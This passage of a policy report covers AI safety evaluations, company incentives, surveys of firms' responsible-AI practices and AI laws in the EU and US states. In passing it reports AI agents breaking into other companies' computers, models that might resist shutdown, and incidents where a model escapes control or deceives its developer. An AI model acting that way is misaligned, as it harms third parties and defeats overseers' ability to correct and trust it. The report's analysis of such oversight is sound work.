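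OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and chose four organisations for it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish what it learns.

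These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the staff's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

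Apollo has some protection. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge, which seems fair. Apollo's four months run into March 2027. The arrangement's value will depend on whether Apollo can report something OpenAI would have preferred to keep quiet.

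Publishing evaluations can also help a careful developer attract customers, who can't see its safety tests but can learn the results from an evaluator who is free to publish them. CNA cites an earlier Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Customers have less reason to trust a favourable report when the developer has more control over what is published.

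### Why the companies acted

Concern for the product could explain most of the pauses. An agent that breaks into other companies' computers endangers any business that uses it, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to fix the fault even if they cared only about sales. But concern for the product doesn't explain why Anthropic gave up the Pentagon contract, since the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions.

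Fear of lawsuits and regulation probably played a part. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, was investigating several AI companies by October. In November California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit came too late to explain the earlier pauses, but a company whose agents have broken into another firm can expect legal trouble before anyone sues. ITPro also concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to admit evaluators, but OpenAI's own statement presents the assessments as support for its commitments under the accord.

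Some of the cooperation predates the recent pressure, so that pressure can't be the whole explanation. METR lists assessments done in partnership with developers as far back as March 2023, when it tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It assessed DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement. Developers facing similar competition have therefore treated the same evaluator very differently.

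Staff may also push a company towards caution. Amodei's claim that responsible practices attract recruits is one sign of this. But employees can apply pressure only if they can object safely. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Its reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

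A planned share listing gives a company and its founders a strong temporary reason to be careful, or at least to keep problems from becoming public, because a serious accident in the months before the sale could cost them billions. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Market observers expected it to raise about $100 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times, and The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reported a planned listing date of 16 November.

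A company that lists its shares must also warn investors about its risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings that models might resist being shut down, and that new models might develop too fast for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. Such warnings help protect a company from the charge that it misled investors, but they don't require it to reduce the risks.

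The same filing shows how expensive a long pause would be. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The New Republic reports that the company has agreed to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. If the payments were spread evenly, six weeks of capacity would cost about $5.5 billion. A developer that delays training still has to pay for all of its capacity, though it can use much of it to serve customers.

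Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will let evaluators in even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the filing understates the company's willingness to accept losses for safety. Amodei's announcement in November that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks supports this, because the company went further than it had led investors to expect. The delay and the lost Pentagon contract are the best evidence that conviction affects what Anthropic does, but neither shows whether it would accept a delay long enough to lose its place in the market.

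Anthropic's charter would allow it to do so. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. The seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other questions after the listing. The Los Angeles Times objects that ordinary shareholders will have no say in how the company is run. This may be an advantage for safety, since shareholders who dislike an expensive delay can't vote out the people who ordered it.

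But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and both groups own shares that a long pause could make less valuable. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it dropped its pledge to pause. Meta is an ordinary company, but Zuckerberg controls most of its votes, so he too can delay a model without other shareholders' approval. Charters and special voting shares allow a company's leaders to put safety ahead of profit but don't require them to.

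## Surveys of companies that use AI or build on it

Most of the evidence on safety practices at companies that use AI or build on it is self-reported in surveys. Large companies report more policies and bigger budgets than small ones, but a company can have a policy without following it, and a small firm may need fewer safeguards of its own.

### The AI Index and McKinsey survey

The AI Index, a research project at Stanford University, surveys companies jointly with the consulting firm McKinsey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the latest results with those of a year earlier. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that about 500 organisations took part between December 2025 and January 2026. The survey has no responses from China. Respondents work on AI governance, risk or investment, so companies too small to have anyone in such a role were unlikely to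 take part.

The questions concern "responsible AI", which includes fairness and privacy as well as safety. McKinsey scores each company's maturity on four levels:

1. The company has developed basic practices.
2. It is integrating them into the organisation.
3. It has all the necessary practices in place.
4. It runs a comprehensive programme that acts before problems arise.

The average score was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier, so a typical company has started the work but is some way from finishing it. Regional averages ranged only from 2.2 in North and Latin America to 2.5 in the Asia-Pacific region. Companies that put a specialist in AI governance or an audit or ethics team in charge averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those with nobody clearly in charge. Appointing someone may improve a company's practices, or companies that already take the subject seriously may be more likely to appoint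 someone.

The share of companies with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. This count is rough because it comes from a question about the effects of such policies, which included having no policy as a possible answer. Better operations were chosen by 36% of respondents, more trust from customers by 30%, better business results by 28% and fewer incidents by 25%. A fifth saw no significant effect. While 19% said policies brought products to market faster, 16% said they slowed them down. Few of these companies report the delay that the race models depend on, but presumably few are racing to build the first powerful AI. Some respondents were probably judging policies they ran themselves.

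The most common obstacles were gaps in knowledge and training (59%), limited budgets or other resources (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%). Only 14% cited a lack of support from executives. A company that lacks knowledge may be neglecting practices that would pay for themselves, perhaps like some of the inspected Californian firms. But the published list doesn't include the most important obstacle in the economic models, that a practice would cost the company more than it saved. A manager who had reached that conclusion might well have chosen "budget".

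Respondents also said which risks were relevant to their company and which it was actively reducing. The table shows seven of the 15 risks.

| Risk | Relevant | Actively reducing it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Unintended actions by AI systems | 44% | 29% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% |
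| National security | 12% | 6% |

An inaccurate answer can lose a company a customer, but other people bear most of the harm from pollution or a threat to national security. The pattern fits the argument about external harm, although a bank or a retailer may also do little about national security because it has no good way to improve it. The gap for unintended actions needs another explanation, because an AI agent that deletes files hurts its owner first. Agents are new, and companies may not yet know how to control them. Companies do hesitate to use them, with 62% of respondents naming security and risk as a main obstacle to using agents at full scale.

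### Spending and company size

Large companies plan to spend far more on responsible AI than smaller ones, but usually a smaller share of their revenue. Among companies with revenue below $1 billion, 40% expected to spend less than $1 million and another 40% between $1 million and $5 million. Among those with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more.

The 60% of companies with revenue below $1 billion that expected to spend at least $1 million would therefore be spending more than 0.1% of their revenue, while the 59% of the largest companies that expected to spend less than $25 million would be spending less than 0.09%. This agrees with the example based on Tsoy's formula, in which the larger travel agency spends less on safety per sale, though fixed costs would produce a similar pattern.

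But a company with revenue just below $1 billion may have thousands of employees. A twenty-person firm could hardly spend $1 million on responsible AI, so the survey probably includes few firms of that size.

McKinsey reports that companies investing $25 million or more in responsible AI had higher maturity scores and were far more likely to say that AI had raised their profits substantially. It concludes that such investment does not hinder innovation. The survey can't establish this, because companies that can afford to spend that much on responsible AI are mostly very large and have probably also spent more on AI itself, which could explain the higher profits. McKinsey also has an interest in the conclusion because it sells advice on AI.

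### Start-ups that turned down business

*Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) surveyed founders and executives at 225 AI start-ups in early 2021. The start-ups had 36 employees on average, and almost half had fewer than 11. Their ethics principles typically dealt with bias, fairness and personal data, not with catastrophic risks.

Of the 160 start-ups in the main analysis, 93 (58%) had such principles. Bessen and colleagues asked these firms whether following the principles had cost them anything:

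- 37 had turned down business.
- 33 had stopped using some of their training data.
- 10 had dismissed an employee.

More than half of the 93, or roughly three in ten of all the start-ups, had done at least one of these things. That is fairly good evidence that small companies will sometimes give up money for their principles, at a time when broad laws covered only one of these subjects, privacy. But the answers don't show how much money they gave up. A start-up that refused one minor order counts the same as one that refused its largest customer, and Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these decisions might have happened anyway.

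Start-ups that shared data with a large technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, 23 points more likely to have turned down business and 15 points more likely to have dropped training data. The large company may insist on principles to protect itself from lawsuits and scandal, teach them through its programmes for start-ups, or choose partners that already have them. The survey can't separate these explanations. If large companies do insist, their concern for their own reputations leads start-ups with little reputation to lose to adopt principles too.

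Start-ups that had already dealt with the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, were 24 percentage points more likely to have AI principles and 18 points more likely to have dropped training data. Complying with one law may leave a firm with staff and habits that make the next precaution cheaper. The result on training data is less convincing, because a start-up counted as having GDPR experience if it had deleted data to comply. Some start-ups may have reported the same deletion as both GDPR compliance and an ethical decision.

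Size mattered less than these connections. About 75% of start-ups with more than 50 employees had principles, compared with 60% of smaller ones. Both figures exceed the overall 58%, so they must come from a different selection of firms. In statistical models that account for technology partners or the GDPR, having ten or fewer employees made almost no difference. These models explain only a small part of why some start-ups have principles and others don't.

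The paper's results on investors are contradictory. Its abstract says that start-ups that had raised money from institutional investors after the earliest stage were more likely to have principles, but its main analysis shows that they were 25 points less likely.

*The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups*, the version Bessen and colleagues published later that year, adds that start-ups with principles were more likely to seek expert advice and to look for more varied training data. In a larger sample of 376 start-ups, mainly from the United States and Europe, Impink (2024) found that almost the same share, 59%, had ethics principles.

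### Small firms that use AI

Most small businesses don't develop or use AI. The International Council for Small Business reports that 17.5% of small firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used AI in 2025, compared with 29.5% of medium-sized firms and 52.1% of large ones.

The best evidence on small users' precautions comes from the OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce*. In late 2024, researchers interviewed more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms, chosen to be representative, in seven countries. Of these firms, 31% used generative AI, which produces text, images, video or sound. A third or fewer of those users were training their staff, setting internal guidelines or looking into copyright and other legal questions. This means that at most about one in ten of all the firms both used generative AI and had guidelines for it. Only 2% of firms prohibited its use instead.

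A newer survey gives more detail but is less reliable. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, OECD, 2026) reports answers from 2,018 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries, collected from late 2025 to early 2026. The firms were customers of online platforms such as Amazon, and 61% of them used AI, a far higher share than among small firms in general. Japanese firms gave 1,376 of the answers, but most of the published figures weight each country equally, so the 23 Finnish firms count as much as all the Japanese ones.

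Of the firms that used AI, 76% relied on simple, ready-made tools for isolated tasks. Only 5% were experimenting with customised or more advanced AI on a limited scale, and 3.6% used such systems across much of the business. The survey's security questions covered computer security in general, not AI safety, but the answers suggest that small firms pay for little outside checking. Only 7% had an external expert assess their security at least once a year, and 12% gave staff formal security training. Nearly half had few or no security measures, although 22% had already suffered a breach.

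### Adoption by firm size

The surveys differ in their questions and years, so the table gives only a rough comparison. A dash means no survey provides a figure.

| Firms | Policy, principles or guidelines | Someone responsible | Testing | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium-sized firms using generative AI, 2024 | A third or fewer | – | – | – |
| Small and medium-sized firms on online platforms, 2025–26 | – | – | – | 7% (computer security only) |
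| AI start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, 2021 | 60% | – | – | – |
| AI start-ups with more than 50 employees, 2021 | 75% | – | – | – |
| Companies in the AI Index and McKinsey survey, 2025–26 | Up to 89% | 91% | – | – |

The 91% in the last row are companies that named a department or role as mainly responsible for AI governance, most often information security, followed by risk and compliance.

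Larger companies are more likely to have an AI policy, but what a firm does with AI also seems to matter. The share of AI-developing start-ups that had AI principles in 2021 was about twice the share of small firms using generative AI that had guidelines in 2024. A start-up that sells an AI product may have to explain to customers how it handles their data, which a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements rarely has to do.

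The lack of figures on testing and outside review is a serious gap, because both cost much more than a policy. The closest figure on testing is that 71% of companies said they were actively reducing inaccuracy, which could mean anything from testing their systems thoroughly to only telling staff to check the output.

### How far to trust the answers

Companies that answer a survey about ethics may be unusually interested in the subject. Only 6% of the start-ups that Bessen and colleagues contacted replied. If start-ups with AI principles were twice as likely to reply as those without, the true share with principles was about 41%, not the 58% found in the survey. Bessen and colleagues adjusted their main analysis for differences in the age and location of the firms that replied, but this can't correct for a difference in interest.

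Respondents may also overrate their company. Fifth Quadrant, a research firm, runs a yearly survey for the Australian government that scores organisations out of 100. Its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) reports an average score of 43 across 418 respondents, one point lower than the year before. The trade-press article *Responsible AI Index 2025 Released* (2025) reports that many organisations overestimated their own maturity. McKinsey's respondents had a particular reason to overrate their companies, since many were describing work they were responsible for. Researchers who score published documents, or check whether firms obey a law, don't have to rely on companies' assessments of themselves.

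Even honest survey respondents may not know what their colleagues do. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025) surveyed 414 people who work on AI development in 43 countries, from managers to testers and security specialists. Their familiarity with ethics principles and ways of reducing risk varied by role, so a manager and a tester at the same company might answer differently.

Self-reports are more useful for comparing answers to the same question than for measuring how safe companies are. If most companies exaggerate to a similar degree, the difference between large and small companies can still be real. A company's statement that it has no guidelines is also more credible than a claim to have them, because the company gains nothing by saying so. The low figures for small firms are therefore probably closer to the truth than the high figures for large ones.

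But a small firm without a policy isn't necessarily careless. It may rely on its supplier's safeguards, like the smaller travel agency, or use AI only for tasks where a mistake does little damage, such as drafting an advertisement. The Australian survey suggests that companies respond to differences in risk. Organisations with high-risk uses of AI had adopted safeguards at nearly twice the rate of those with low-risk uses, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool*.

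But a supplier can't protect a firm from all of its own mistakes. The supplier of an accountant's chatbot may be unable to tell when an employee pastes in a client's confidential records, or sends a client invented tax advice without checking it. A page of rules for staff would cost the accountant almost nothing, so neither reliance on suppliers nor high fixed costs can fully explain why so few small users have guidelines. Lack of time may be part of the reason, at least for training. In the survey by Bianchini and colleagues, 38% of firms said a lack of time for training made it difficult to adopt digital tools.

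## Laws: whom they bind, what they cost and whether firms comply

A law can make a company adopt a practice that would otherwise lose it money, if the law covers the company and somebody enforces it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk, but only the richest frontier developers face fines under them. The European Union's AI Act applies to much smaller firms, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until the end of 2027.

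### The main laws

The table includes the changes that the EU made in July 2026. The "operations" are the calculations that computers perform to train a model.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Suppliers of any size; extra duties above about 10^25 operations | Documentation; for the most capable models, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
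| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers and business users of any size | Risk management, documentation, accuracy, human oversight | The same, but whichever is lower for small firms | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500m revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1m per violation | January 2026 |
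| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours and registration with the state | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended EU act, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the postponement of its deadlines. Systems that help decide who gets a job, a university place or a loan count as high-risk and must comply from December 2027. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2028.

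The three state laws divide developers into two levels. Under the California act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which is the risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

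California's act requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic facts about each new model and report critical incidents, but it sets civil penalties only for large developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also limit their main fines to large developers. For a smaller developer, these duties are therefore not much stronger than a voluntary commitment.

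Large developers may not have had to change much either. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The law adds a fine for misleading the public about the framework or breaking it, which also gives developers a reason to promise less. Each developer still decides what its framework contains, and can weaken it later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, a change the law does not forbid.

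Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to regulate large developers in this way and the first to require independent audits. In the engrossed bill (the version that one chamber passes to the other), neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days. Under the White House accord, by contrast, audit reports go to a committee of the company's board.

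The state laws may not survive unchanged. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that expects such a challenge to succeed has less reason to prepare to comply.

### Firms outside the laws

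The next table applies these rules to the five classes of firm.

| Class of firm | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, diversified companies | Covered if they supply a model | Covered if the use is high-risk | Covered if they train a frontier model |
| Specialised frontier developers | Covered | Covered if the use is high-risk | Covered |
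| Smaller developers | Covered, usually without the extra duties | Covered if the use is high-risk | Exempt, or basic duties without fines |
| Downstream firms that build products | Exempt unless they retrain a model heavily | Covered if the use is high-risk | Exempt |
| Firms that only use AI | Exempt | Lighter duties if the use is high-risk | Exempt |

An accountant's office that uses a chatbot to draft letters has almost no duties under any of these rules. If it used AI to rank job applicants, it would have some duties from December 2027, however small it was. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a developer may leave all the safety work to its customer. The EU act reduces this danger by binding both the developer of an AI model and the firm that turns it into a high-risk product.

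The EU lets small firms submit simpler technical documents, run a quality system scaled to their size and get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they test products under an authority's supervision. *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), by the app developers' trade association ACT, reports that the July amendments extended this help to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. ACT had lobbied for the extension, arguing that companies outgrow the definition of a small firm long before they can afford a large platform's compliance staff.

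### When the threat of a fine is enough

A firm that considers only money compares the cost of complying with the fine it can expect if it doesn't. It complies when

chance of being fined > cost of compliance / size of the fine.

Suppose compliance costs €2 million and the fine is €15 million. The firm complies if the chance of a fine is above about 13%. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover is €300 million, so a chance of about 0.7% is enough to justify the same €2 million. An authority could therefore influence a very large company with much less frequent checks than a smaller one would need.

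Small firms also face a lower cap for breaches involving high-risk systems. Under Article 99 of the act, their maximum fine is the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum, rather than the higher, according to *EU AI Act penalties enforcement*, a compliance guide. The July amendments gave somewhat larger companies similar treatment. The next table keeps the cost of compliance at 2 million euros or dollars and assumes that the authority imposes the maximum fine.

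| Firm | Maximum fine | Chance of a fine that makes compliance pay |
|---|---|---|
| EU, turnover of €10bn | €300m | 0.7% |
| EU, fixed maximum | €15m | 13% |
| EU, high-risk system, turnover of €150m | €4.5m | 44% |
| EU, high-risk system, turnover of €50m | €1.5m | No chance is high enough |
| California, one violation | $1m | No chance is high enough |

The last two results are too pessimistic, because a firm that is caught usually has to comply as well as pay the fine. The chance of being caught needed to make compliance worthwhile is then the cost of compliance divided by the sum of that cost and the fine. This barely changes the threshold when the fine is €15 million (12% instead of 13%), but in the last two cases it falls to 57% and 67%. A developer may also commit several violations, which in New York would cost up to $4 million for two and $7 million for three.

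The lower cap does not seem to protect small developers of general-purpose models. Article 101 sets their maximum fine at 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, "whichever is higher" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 101*). A start-up with a turnover of €5 million could in principle be fined three times its annual turnover. If it sold a high-risk recruitment tool instead, the maximum would be €150,000. The European Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so the start-up is unlikely to face the full €15 million.

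California's fines are tiny for the companies they apply to. OpenAI, with annualized revenue of $40 billion, takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.2 billion. If SB 53 changes such a company's behaviour, it is more likely to be because a public lawsuit would be embarrassing or might give evidence to people seeking damages. In the EU, authorities can also order a company to withdraw a product, which may deter a firm with only one product far more than a fine would.

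### What compliance costs

The best-known figures for the cost of complying with the AI Act are estimates from before it became law. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that the act's main requirements would add about €29,300, or 17%, to the cost of an AI system that takes €170,000 to develop. More than a third of this was for accuracy and robustness, which customers value too, and about a quarter was for human oversight. The Commission's own impact assessment gave a much lower figure for a system of the same price, €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that it complied. Such estimates differ partly because a careful firm would do some of the work without a law, and analysts disagree about how much of that work to count.

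The largest item is a quality management system, meaning a company's written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. Renda and colleagues put the cost at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, for a company that starts with nothing. The burden depends heavily on size:

| Annual turnover | Set-up cost as a share of turnover | Yearly cost as a share of turnover |
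|---|---|---|
| €5m | 3.9% to 6.6% | 1.4% |
| €50m | 0.4% to 0.7% | 0.14% |
| €10bn | 0.002% to 0.003% | 0.0007% |

These shares assume that every firm pays the same cost. A large company with many products would pay more, and small firms should pay less because the rules let them scale the system to their size. Even so, a €5 million firm could pay more to set up the system than the €150,000 it could be fined.

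The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, used the same study to argue in 2021 that the act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. It also warned that a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to make one high-risk system comply, and lose 40% of its profit. The €400,000 is roughly the highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance. Renda and two colleagues replied that the think tank had treated too much of the AI industry as high-risk, when the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be, and that many firms already had a quality system. Their reply is convincing on the €31 billion, but less so for a start-up that sells a high-risk product and has no quality system yet.

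Uncertainty about the rules adds to the cost. The European Commission argued in its proposal to amend the act that late technical standards risked raising compliance costs significantly. A large company can pay lawyers to guess what a vague rule requires, but a small one may have to choose between spending too much and leaving the market. The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the act imposed disproportionate burdens on start-ups, and cites the Commission's forecast that simplification would save up to €5 billion by 2029. That figure is poor evidence of what AI safety duties cost, because it covers the Commission's wider changes to digital rules and the association represents companies that would benefit from those changes.

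### Employers under New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is an early test of whether firms obey a law on AI. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to choose among job applicants must have the tools independently audited for race and sex bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers. Only 18 (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) a notice for applicants. The rest didn't necessarily break the law. Some used no such tool, and others could decide that theirs didn't count, because the city's rules exempt a tool if its score never outweighs the other factors in a decision. Outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, so they can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking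 the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

Audits usually divide the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. A result below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, but almost every published result was above that level. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have stopped using their tools or not published their audits, since a published audit could help a rejected applicant to sue.

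Other evidence suggests that weak enforcement was part of the problem. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received very few, perhaps because applicants did not know that a machine had rejected them. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, although each day can count as a separate violation.

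Even an employer that obeys the law may learn little from its audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, report problems with the data's reliability and with which groups the audits include. They work for a firm that sells auditing software, so they have an interest in more demanding audits, but they have examined many audits done under the law.

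The frontier laws avoid the first of these problems because revenue and computing power are easier to establish than the influence of a hiring score, and only a few companies meet the thresholds. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, so a regulator could examine every one.

But outsiders will find it hard to judge whether developers obey. California keeps incident reports confidential and is due to publish its first anonymized summary in January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A developer has to report that a model escaped control only if somebody dies or is injured, the harm is catastrophic, or the model deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. A developer might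 therefore not have to report an AI agent's break-in at another company.

The EU has stronger powers to check compliance. A regulation published on EUR-Lex covers how the Commission will examine general-purpose models, including by requesting access to source code and appointing independent experts. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models only since August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether the EU's code of practice works. Signing the code shows that a developer wants an easier way to demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't show that the developer has complied.

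### Small firms after the EU's data-protection law

The GDPR has applied to firms of nearly all sizes since May 2018. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, compared companies that were more and less exposed to it through sales to Europe. On average, exposed companies' profits fell by 8% and their sales by 2%. Profits fell almost twice as much at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

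In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. The exits hurt the firms that made the apps and the people who liked them, but some of the apps may have been profitable only because they used personal data in ways the law was meant to prevent.

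The law also raised market concentration, at least for a while. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

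This suggests that a safety law could harm small developers in a second way. Besides paying more to comply, they could lose customers who fear being held responsible for a supplier's faults and so choose the best-known supplier. A bank that needs documents for a high-risk system may prefer to buy from Microsoft even if a start-up's model is just as safe. Clear certificates would help the start-up if it could afford them.

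The comparison with the GDPR is closest for the EU's high-risk rules, which also apply to firms of every size. It is much less useful for the state laws, which exempt most small firms. In Bessen and colleagues' survey, start-ups with experience of the GDPR were more likely to have AI principles, so the law may even have helped to spread careful habits.

### Do the rules protect large companies?

Critics of AI regulation say that large companies favour rules because the rules burden smaller rivals. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) note in *AI Governance through Markets* that AI rules are increasingly criticised as anti-competitive. The critics' argument is sound in principle, because fixed costs are larger relative to a small firm's revenue. A large company could lose money on compliance and still gain overall if a smaller rival stopped competing.

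Supporters of the state laws reply that the thresholds exempt those rivals, which is largely correct on the text of the laws. Companies with revenue below $500 million don't have to write a framework or pay for an audit, so a $2 million requirement would cost any company bound by it at most 0.4% of its revenue. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

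The lobbying record doesn't fit the charge well either. Anthropic supported SB 53, but an analysis by the California State Assembly lists two industry groups as opposed and three more as opposed unless legislators amended it. One of those three, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counts Google, Amazon and Meta among its members. These companies could most easily afford to comply, so they should have welcomed the bill if they thought it would hold back start-ups.

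New York's experience also suggests that companies don't lobby on AI safety laws in order to burden smaller rivals. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the governor scaled back the requirements after pressure from the technology industry. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the changes included cutting the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and replacing a threshold based on computing with one based on revenue. Companies that wanted to burden smaller rivals would have asked for a lower threshold and stricter duties for everyone.

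By 2026 the largest specialised developers had become more favourable to such laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reports, even though it would subject them to yearly audits. They may have wanted common rules that also bind their closest competitors, as in the race models. They may also have preferred a modest law to a stricter one, or wanted states to adopt the same rules so that companies could comply once. The laws cost them little because they already published frameworks, while a rival that had not done so would have more work to do. That rival would be another company with more than $500 million in revenue, such as xAI's owner, rather than a start-up.

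This criticism applies more strongly to the EU's high-risk rules, which have no size threshold and impose substantial fixed costs. Evidence from the GDPR suggests that small technology firms would suffer most. The EU has responded by delaying the rules, simplifying the paperwork and lowering fines, which small firms' associations requested. These changes weaken the criticism but also the incentive to comply, since the firms with the highest costs relative to their size now risk the smallest fines.

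Exemptions also reduce safety, since they let newcomers compete by taking more risk, as in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has not yet sold anything could train one of the world's most capable models without having to write a safety framework. New York's earlier threshold, based on computing, would have been better suited to covering such a company.

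The number of companies in this position could grow. Crowell reports projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of their developers may have revenue below $500 million and so escape the main fines. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and told the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

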